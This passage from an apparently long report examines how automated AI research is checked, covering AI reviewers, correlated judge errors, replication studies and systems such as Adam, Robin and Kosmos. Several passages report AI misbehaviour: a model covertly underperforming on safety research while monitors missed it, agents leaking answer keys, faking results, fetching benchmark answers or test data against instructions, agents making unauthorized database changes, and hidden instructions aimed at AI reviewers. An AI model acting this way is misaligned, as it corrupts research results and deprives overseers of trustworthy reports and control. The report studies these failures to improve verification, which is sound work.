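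The third condition is that the decision to stop depends only on data the loop has already used. This is easy to satisfy if fixed code makes the decision.

Huang and colleagues report that POPPER kept its rate of false claims within the set limit in six fields. It also matched nine PhD-level specialists at judging biological hypotheses and took about a tenth of the time.

The 5% limit applies to one hypothesis at a time, so a loop that tests 1,000 false ones could still make up to 50 false claims on average. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5%, it would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000. An endless loop can give each new hypothesis a smaller share of the 5%. One simple scheme gives hypothesis number k a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 0.05. The hundredth hypothesis would then need a total of 202,000. Most laboratories would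 do better to keep a lower threshold, accept some false leads and retest promising hypotheses with new data.

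## Using AI reviewers to check AI research

An AI reviewer is a language model that looks for errors in research by people or by other AI systems. The main argument for using one is that people can't read everything that automated research produces. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a project that generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies between January and April 2026. Skilled reviewers for all of them would have cost too much, so at first nobody knew how good the papers were. AI reviews are far cheaper. In another project, a journal founded by AI agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. AI can also repeat some analyses. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* that AI working alone reproduced social science results 37% of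 the time, though they still consider human experts indispensable.

The main objection to AI reviewers is that a reviewer trained on much the same data as the author may make the same mistakes, and a second test that misses the same errors as the first adds almost nothing. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a team in a protein-design competition that had a separate agent review the other agents' work. The review helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

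### Finding planted errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a test for AI reviewers called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It has a codebook of errors that could spoil a policy study and a method for measuring a reviewer's recall, which is the share of known errors of those types that it finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

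The 99% figure applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, as bad papers often do. The reviewers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

A reviewer can get high recall by objecting to everything, so its precision matters too, meaning the share of its alarms that are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with the help of an expert, but on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so their precision result doesn't describe the model that reached 99% recall. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and the reviewer finds 99 of them. Its precision then depends on how often it flags a sound paper (these rates are invented):

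| Sound papers wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 52% |
| 30% | 270 | 27% |

False alarms can be very common. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. Claude Opus 5 flagged 13,678 possible errors in their notes and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to check. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these. One rejected 81.3% and the other 90.6%, leaving about 1,100 and 550 errors respectively, so the choice between them could double the error count. Some of the rejected errors may have been real, since these models can also be wrong.

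Researchers can test an AI reviewer by planting a known error in a finished project. Luo and colleagues, for example, edited an AI scientist's code so that the training data included the test data, and then changed the logs to match. With this method, researchers know what the reviewer should find, but planted errors are probably easier to find than unknown ones. They belong to types that somebody has already thought of. They may also clash with the rest of the paper, whereas an author who makes a real mistake usually builds the rest of the paper on it. And a planted error may not be one that the reviewer's own model would make, so a high score doesn't show that the reviewer can catch errors that it and the author would both make.

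Results on real errors have been much worse. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of them, with a precision of 6.1%. In June 2026, Toda (2026) asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance.

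These studies don't refute the CRED result. The first used models from the period when CRED's own recall was low, and the second had only four papers, whose errors human referees had already missed. But the 99% rate is evidence about one known error in one kind of paper, so a team shouldn't expect the same rate on mistakes made by its own AI research loop.

### What happened when 936 agents reviewed one another

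The largest study of AI scientists checking each other is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or examined small language models, so another agent could check a result by running code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

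Maier reports that almost a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents found mistakes in their own claims and publicly corrected them before publishing, issuing 32 corrections in all. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish failures. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

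The agents' journal provides the best comparison between reading a paper and checking its code. When its referees stopped working for a while because their credit had run out, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each:

- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover
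- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Referees who saw only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. This penalises honesty, and a loop that revised its papers until such a referee had no objections could delete the disclosure without fixing the flaw.

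A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees' criticisms are therefore useful leads, but about half of the major ones did not overturn the conclusion, and a team that checked only the major ones would miss almost a quarter of the criticisms that did.

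The agents were worst at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof of no effect, although a study with low statistical power can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The numbers in such a graph can match the saved files, so recomputing them would not reveal the mistake.

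Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work. This finding comes from two Gemini models that read 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints, and scored the agents about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did no better than the human ones. The raters saw only the text, and all 21 text-only judges that the researchers tested in the same project failed a basic check involving text with scrambled words. Maier also notes that many agents used the same model families and shared blind spots. The evidence that agents can find faults by running code is much stronger than the evidence that their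 papers are more rigorous than people's.

### Reviewers that answer "uncertain"

A reviewer can avoid mistakes by not committing to a verdict. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, presented at a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether groups of agents that propose, criticise and try to refute claims make fewer false discoveries. It used five models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, interpreting artificial statistical experiments and judging whether an idea was new.

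The measure was the false discovery rate:

false discovery rate = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became so cautious that they often answered "uncertain". In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined. A reviewer can also have a false discovery rate of zero and still miss most of the true results. Suppose a loop makes 40 true claims and 60 false ones. A reviewer that accepts two of the true claims and marks the other 98 claims "uncertain" has a false discovery rate of zero, but it fails to recognise 38 true results.

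GPT-5.4 had the opposite fault. It accepted nearly every claim, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false (its false discovery rate). When a reviewer accepts nearly everything, this rate is close to the share of submitted claims that were false, so GPT-5.4's review can have filtered out very little. Repeatedly asking a model to refine its own answer increased the false discovery rate in all five models.

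*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that better pipeline design alone can't remove these biases. Its results don't fully support that conclusion, since Yu and colleagues' scaffold, EpiCompass, reduced unsupported claims. But a design that makes one model cautious can make another careless, so teams should retest the reviewer whenever they change the model.

"Uncertain" is still a useful answer when the data don't settle a question. The team should report how often the reviewer gives it, alongside the error rate on the claims the reviewer did decide. The loop should treat a claim marked "uncertain" as untested, not as passed.

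### How often different models make the same mistake

Many teams try to avoid shared errors by using several models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this helps. Their judges had to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and the researchers compared each choice with a reference answer. They then calculated the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones is roughly:

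effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. This made the three judges equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss on another task, where nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

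Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Frontier models had much less in common with small open-weight models, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. These figures make it possible to estimate what a second judge would add to a frontier judge that is right 92% of the time:

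| Second judge | Share of the first judge's mistakes it would catch | Share of correct verdicts it would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Frontier model from another company | 40% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 33% |

The small model would catch more mistakes, but when it disagreed with the first judge, it would usually be wrong. Still, mixed panels had the best majority vote on one of the two datasets. On the other, the three frontier judges did better without the small models.

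Part of the measured correlation may come from wrong reference answers in the tests. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges seem to share a mistake. If three judges were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 3% of the reference answers were wrong, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. That is well below the measured 0.56, so a few wrong reference answers could explain a good part of the correlation but wouldn't explain all of it.

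Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that range comes from other research.

Errors won't necessarily become more independent as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company also agreed somewhat more. Using one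 model's answers to grade the others overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones.

A majority vote can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A team that gets one dissenting review should therefore investigate the objection before going with the majority, ideally by finding a calculation or experiment that would settle the disagreement.

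### What a reviewer needs to see

Luo and colleagues tested how much seeing the full record of a project helps an AI reviewer. For each of the four faults they had looked for in AI scientists, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash rules for recognising the fault, and it judged each project either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

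| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Peeking at test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting only the flattering score | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the AI reviewer saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, which is barely better than guessing. With the full record, it did much better, flagging 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. But if only one project in ten had the fault, only 22% of the projects it flagged would be faulty.

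The reviewer always got the logs and code together, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. The experiment also used a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably make better use of the logs and code. A better model might not do better with the paper alone, though, because the paper may have contained no trace of the faults that Luo and colleagues planted by editing the code and logs.

A full record doesn't help if the reviewer reads it uncritically. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents that could change a company's database. In 11 cases, an agent made an unauthorized change. An AI judge approved 10 or 11 of them, whether or not it had the transcript or the company's policy, and a stronger judge still approved six. A simple program that compared the actual changes with the expected ones caught all 11, though someone must specify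 the expected changes in advance, and 11 cases is a small sample. The AI judge's consistency also didn't show that it was right, since it repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

Letting an AI reviewer run code isn't always enough to catch errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined why AI judges accept wrong solutions. On puzzles that required finding a hidden rule, 89% to 100% of these mistakes occurred because the judge tested the proposed rule on examples the proposer had already worked through, but not on the new case the rule was supposed to solve. Wason's students were misled by the same kind of positive testing, but here the proposer had also picked the tests.

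A reviewer should therefore receive four things:

- the raw output and logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- the code and data, with a place to run them
- the plan and the decision rule, as the loop recorded them before the analysis
- test cases that the author didn't choose

Raw output matters because a summary can hide a failure, as Trehan and Chopra found with their evaluating agent.

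Automated monitors can also miss when a model does worse work on one kind of research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

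### Self-checks in laboratory software

Mistakes in a physical laboratory are best found before the robot starts. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that turns a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. Before the system sends the instructions, a language model checks them and corrects any errors it finds. The system can repeat this check until it judges the instructions free of errors.

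The researchers compared guided checks, in which the model works through a list of things to verify, such as consistent units, the timing of delays and the handling of transfers between plates, with unguided checks, in which it is just asked to look for errors. Guided checks did more to correct the procedure. Unguided checks were better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals but sometimes introduced unnecessary steps, such as adding water twice. A laboratory could use both and remove duplicate steps with fixed code.

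The team tested 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments, running each version ten times. The final version's instructions loaded successfully for four of the experiments and had occasional problems for the fifth, which used several plates. Instructions can load even if the chemistry is wrong, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments.

AutoLabs produced significantly better results when an expert systems engineer worked with it. It was less accurate when users without that expertise answered its questions than when it resolved them itself. Adding a person therefore does not by itself guard against errors.

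Even the expert missed some errors, including omitted commands for the stirring speed, settings assigned to the wrong plate and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. Ordinary software should be able to catch at least the first of these easily, by rejecting any stirring step without a speed. The expert's time is better spent on questions that a rule like this can't answer, such as whether the planned procedure would test the hypothesis.

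AutoLabs' weakest feature is its stopping rule, because it depends on the model's confidence. CRED's reviewers gave unreliable confidence scores, and in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, repeated self-refinement made results worse. Those were different tasks, and a checklist probably helps, but it would be safer to stop when the instructions pass a fixed set of tests.

### Choosing a reviewer

If a team can make only one improvement to its AI reviewer, it should let the reviewer run the code. A script that recomputes a number gives the same result however persuasive the paper is. A reviewer that only reads is also easier to manipulate. Torres mentions cases in which researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in published figures. The reviewer still needs to read the paper to check its interpretation, for example to notice that it treats a weak null result as proof of no effect.

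A closed loop already produces its own logs and code, so giving the AI reviewer the full record rather than the paper should be easy. The added cost is mainly for the reviewer's time. A review costs a few cents, so even a hundredfold increase would be small compared with the cost of most experiments. A team that buys a loop from a company should ask for access to the full record in the contract, since it can't reconstruct the abandoned runs later.

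Whether the reviewer comes from the same model family or a different one matters less than many people assume. A different family is preferable because models tend to be lenient toward work from their own family, but the reviewer's agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. MoltJournal, another journal for AI agents, draws its review panels from different model families where possible. A less similar check, such as a simple rule or a different statistical method, may add more than another large language model.

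*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) combines all three choices. One agent formulates a question, does the research and writes a paper. A reviewer from another model family then re-runs the study from its records before the agent revises the paper. All five reported runs produced a paper whose results others can recompute, and the calculations needed only a laptop. AI reviewers that read only the papers judged them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, but this is weaker evidence of quality than the repeatability of the calculations.

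Before relying on any reviewer, a team can test it on the loop's own work. The team could plant faults in copies of 20 finished projects, mix them with 20 unaltered copies and count how many of each the reviewer flags. Before treating a flag on an unaltered copy as a false alarm, the team should investigate it, because it may point to a real, unnoticed error.

Re-running the analysis can't correct a faulty measurement. A reviewer that ran the A-Lab's fitting program again on the same scan would have found the same crystal, and the saved files would have matched the paper.

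## Using independent laboratories and held-out human review

Finding a faulty measurement takes a new measurement that doesn't share the fault, so the faults a check can find depend on what it changes. New people may question an assumption that the loop's developers take for granted. A different instrument can expose a constant offset, a fresh sample can expose a contaminated one, and a different method can expose an artifact of the original technique. It also helps if the people checking have no stake in the result, since anyone hoping for a success is likely to count borderline results as successes.

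*Discovery Foundation Models* treats independence as a matter of degree, and many checks are independent in only one way. The paper asks for stronger tests when a claim would commit a lot of resources, change laboratory practice or feed back into the discovery system. Li suggests that every report state which stage its claim has reached: computational candidate, laboratory support, independent replication or demonstrated cause. The A-Lab's developers narrowed their claim of 41 new compounds only after outside chemists challenged it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) uses this case to argue that evidence should match the claim.

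### Three ways to repeat a study

People use "replication" loosely for three different checks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) separates them by what stays the same:

| Check | Data | Analysis | Errors it can find | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | Misreported numbers, missing steps, invented data | A poor choice of analysis, a faulty instrument |
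| Robustness check | Same | Other reasonable analyses | A result that depends on one choice | A faulty instrument, an unusual sample |
| Replication | New | Usually the same | A lucky result, selective reporting, a bad batch | A fault in the design, or in an instrument that both studies use |

Running the original code again repeats any bug in it. Someone who writes new code from the description of the method is more likely to notice the bug.

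A closed loop can reproduce its own results in minutes and get alternative analyses from other agents. It can also collect new data, but with its own robot and reader. Faults in the experimental design are even harder to detect. One such fault is a confounder, a difference between two groups, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. If a loop always measures its new recipes in the morning and its old ones in the afternoon, a replication that keeps this schedule will keep the error. Ding and colleagues found almost no independent checks for confounders in comparisons designed by agents.

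### How often human research holds up

Loops need a fair standard of comparison, and human research doesn't hold up perfectly either. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), a group called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals with new data. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were half as large on average. (Despite the title, this was a test of replication in the sense used above.)

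A much larger programme called SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. Its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and ran each of the three checks on a different subset:

| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 143 | 54% matched precisely, and 74% at least approximately |
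| Robustness | 100, each with at least five new analysts | 74% of the new analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or no clear answer, and 2% to the opposite |
| Replication | 164 | 49% gave a significant result with the original pattern |

Reproduction depended heavily on what the researchers had shared. Results matched precisely for 77% of papers when both data and code were available, but for only 11% when the SCORE team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

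The replication figure comes from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Tyner and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the failed replications, because other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, as with Registered Reports, and the typical replication had a 99.6% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But the effects were smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

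Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, which tend to include some inflated by chance. The papers also weren't a random sample, since researchers had to be willing and able to repeat the studies. Success rates ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions of "replicated" that Tyner and colleagues tried.

Newer papers may do better on reproduction, the easiest of the three checks. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, reports that a companion study led by Abel Brodeur could reproduce 85% of economics and political science papers from 2022–23. In SCORE, 72% of economics papers and 66% of political science papers matched precisely, so the like-for-like improvement is more modest than the huge jump Saunders describes from SCORE's 54%, which covers all the social sciences.

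Saunders also points out that economics did well on reproduction but had the lowest replication rate, 42.5%, while education was weak on reproduction and had the highest, 63.1%. But only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers went through replication, and differences this large between fields could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76). The Center for Open Science's own conclusion is safer, that doing well on one check is weak evidence of how a paper will do on another.

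*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a replication rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. (The 55% counts claims rather than papers.) That objection is reasonable when judging a field, but an AI research loop only needs to estimate how much to rely on a published claim, which doesn't require a target rate.

### What a loop should take from published results

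A loop that treats published claims as established will build on many that fail with new data, at least in these fields. Even when a claim is true, relying on its published effect size can lead the loop to run too small a study. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A study needs about 123 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has only about a 20% chance of detecting it, and the loop might record a true hypothesis as refuted. An 80% chance would require about 780 participants.

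SCORE tested whether software could screen the literature for claims that are likely to fail. Groups of people predicted which findings would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy, but none of three automated methods was consistently effective. According to Saunders, the best AI model in a later competition reached 68.5%. Current models might do better, and a team can find out by testing its own model on replications completed after the model was trained.

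Since an AI research loop stores its own data and code, almost all its results should reproduce, and any failure is a sign that something is badly wrong. But even if every result reproduced, that wouldn't show how many would replicate in new experiments.

SCORE covered studies of people, who vary more than most chemicals do, so its 49% figure doesn't apply directly to a materials laboratory. However, Tyner and colleagues cite similar results from preclinical cancer biology.

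### Adam's hypotheses, checked by hand

The robot Adam provides an early example of an outside check on a closed loop. It tested 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes encode 13 enzymes. Biologists thought that yeast had these enzymes but hadn't identified the genes. Adam grew strains that lacked a suspected gene, added nutrients and compared the growth curves with those of normal yeast. In 2009 its developers reported that the experiments supported 12 hypotheses with no earlier evidence.

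Growth is indirect evidence, because losing a gene can change growth for many reasons. The developers therefore tested three hypotheses about a single enzyme more directly. They purified the protein that each gene produces and found, in manual tests, that all three proteins could catalyze the enzyme's reaction.

The researchers also searched the literature on all 20 hypotheses and found strong existing evidence for six of them. Adam had treated these six as open questions only because its database was incomplete. Adam's own experiments had failed to support one of the six (p = 0.14), a result that was probably a false negative. The search also turned up a possible error for another gene.

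Together, the two checks supported eight of the 20 hypotheses and cast doubt on one. The other 11 had no outside check, and the tests by hand covered only two of the 12 new findings. Three out of three is a good result, but the sample is small, and all three concerned the same enzyme.

The people who checked Adam's hypotheses were not independent of the project, although their method was. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped to build Adam's model of yeast metabolism, designed the basic format of its experiments and then analysed its hypotheses. Their involvement matters less than it would if the result were a judgement call, because a purified protein either drives the reaction or it doesn't. It could still have affected which hypotheses they chose to test.

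### Robin and Kosmos

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes an AI scientist, also called Robin, that looked for existing drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and suggested drugs to do this. Its developers tested the drugs on cells, then Robin analysed the data and suggested more. The best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug.

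Robin's analysis indicated that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both found an increase, so the basic claim survived this robustness check, but anyone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial would want to know which estimate is more accurate. Robin can run ten analyses and combine them, but all ten could share the same questionable choice about, for example, which cells to exclude.

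Ghareeb and colleagues call ripasudil a validated candidate. The evidence comes from a cell experiment that Robin's own developers ran, using fluorescent beads instead of the natural debris Robin had suggested. On Li's scale this is laboratory support, and the next step would be an independent replication.

Kosmos, a later system from some of the same developers, works on existing datasets. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on, which made it harder for them to follow its reasoning into the same mistake. The counts below are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages:

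| Type of statement | Upheld |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The interpretations were the least accurate, and they matter most because that is where a discovery usually lies. With only 19 in the sample, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors partly to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. They also say a typical discovery in a Kosmos report rests on 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of those would be wrong.

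The developers chose the three reports as representative rather than drawing them at random. When an expert was unsure about a statement because it was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Neither choice is unreasonable, but each gave the developers, who had a stake in the result, some influence over the score.

The paper presents seven discoveries, and its checks on them changed quite different things. In one case Kosmos analysed brain chemistry data from cooled mice and matched the unpublished human analysis almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Both analyses used the same measurements, so the match shows that Kosmos can do the statistics but couldn't reveal a fault in the data. In another, Kosmos found that certain genes become less active with age in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain. The researchers saw the same decline, though smaller, in data from a different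 research group. That is a better test. Here is what each check changed:

| Finding | New in the check | Same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Adam: three genes for one enzyme | Method of measurement | Research team |
| Robin: ripasudil | Analyst | Data, experiment, research team |
| Kosmos: cooled mice | Analyst | Data |
| Kosmos: ageing brain cells | Data, from another laboratory | Research team |

The ageing result is still a pattern of gene activity. Kosmos proposed that this pattern causes immune cells to remove the neurons, but testing that would require an experiment that changes the genes' activity.

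Google's AI co-scientist generates hypotheses but doesn't run or analyse experiments, as Mitchener and colleagues note. A laboratory success with one of its ideas is therefore evidence about its proposals, but not about whether a system that tests its own hypotheses can correct its errors.

### Tests by people who didn't build the system

A few groups have tested AI scientists built by others. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared Kosmos with their own system. Kosmos came second at classifying variable stars, with 85.1% accuracy on held-out data against 86.2% for theirs, a difference that could be due to chance. They excluded Kosmos from the test on predicting the effects of protein mutations because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet. As competitors, they too had a stake in the results, but they disclose that an earlier run of their own system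 had downloaded test data against instructions.

Students at the University of Washington spent several weeks with AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2 that ranks its findings by surprise, meaning how far they depart from its expectations. In Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, one team reports that when it used data from 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor designs, about half the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. Real reactor measurements produced about 15 possible leads. A mistake in the data can be as surprising as a discovery, so the more a system favours surprising results, the more its top results need outside checking.

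In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British funding agency ARIA tested AI agents in invented worlds whose laws it knew. The agents had to discover about five hidden laws in each world by experiment. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, but no model found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and didn't penalise false laws, so the scores measure what the models can discover but not how often they are wrong. In early runs some agents read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from each other, a precaution that an outside test of a loop also needs.

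These tests are useful but scattered. Fang and colleagues conclude that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but that evidence for the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

### The dispute over a new enzyme system

An outside check may also need to establish whether a finding is new. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from a biology laboratory where Claude agents propose hypotheses and human scientists test them. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some biologists objected that earlier work existed and that the company was overstating the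 result. One widely shared post argued that finding odd clusters like this is often the easy part.

In October, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the Claude-led discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

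If the two groups reached the same result separately, the pattern is more likely to be real, though less of a discovery. They could still share an error if they searched the same databases. If the Copenhagen work reached the agents, their result adds little. Reviewers could check the agents' logs for that material and use dated records from both groups to settle who was first. Neither check would establish what the enzyme system does, which was still unknown in early October.

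### Designing a held-out human review

Independent laboratories are too slow and expensive to test everything a loop produces. A cheaper check is held-out human review, in which people who took no part in the loop see the raw evidence before they see its conclusion. It could work like this:

1. Freeze the list: the software lists every result from a period, including failures, abandoned runs and results marked "uncertain".
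2. Draw at random: someone outside the team draws one sample from the successes and another from the failures.
3. Plant errors: a colleague who won't be reviewing adds cases with known mistakes, such as a swapped sample or a wrong unit.
4. Show the raw data: the reviewer gets the measurements and the question, and writes down an answer.
5. Reveal the loop's conclusion: the reviewer compares the two and tries to explain any difference.
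6. Publish the counts: the report gives the errors found in each sample and the share of planted errors that the reviewers caught.

The random draw prevents the team from submitting only its best work. Rejected hypotheses need a separate sample because a loop can also reject true ones, as Adam apparently did with one of its genes, and it rarely returns to them.

Planting errors is a way to test how well reviewers find mistakes, and they may be much worse at it than people assume. Queen and colleagues put deliberate errors into a paper by their AI scientist and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and together they found one planted error, an average of 0.25 each. Another four could also question an AI agent with access to the full research record, and they averaged 3.5. The groups are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but if the first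 four had reviewed a real project and reported no problems, their approval would have been almost no evidence that the work was sound.

An audit agent like this is useful, but it brings back some of the shared errors that human review should avoid. Reviewers would do well to record their own reading before questioning the agent.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have used a similar safeguard for decades. In a blind analysis, they hide the final answer from themselves until they have fixed their method. One way is to have a computer add a secret number s to the result:

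displayed value = measured value + s

While the secret offset s is in place, the team can still look for faults, for example by comparing this month's data with last month's, because s cancels out of the difference. But nobody can tell whether a correction brings the result closer to the one they expect, so they aren't tempted to stop looking for mistakes once the two match. When the analysis is final, the team removes s and publishes the result, whatever it is. In the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a subatomic particle, people outside the collaboration kept the secret setting.

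Physicists also plant fake signals in their data. In 2010 a few members of the team behind LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector, secretly inserted one. Their colleagues detected it, analysed it and prepared a paper before learning it was fake. This tested the whole process, including the people, on a case with a known answer.

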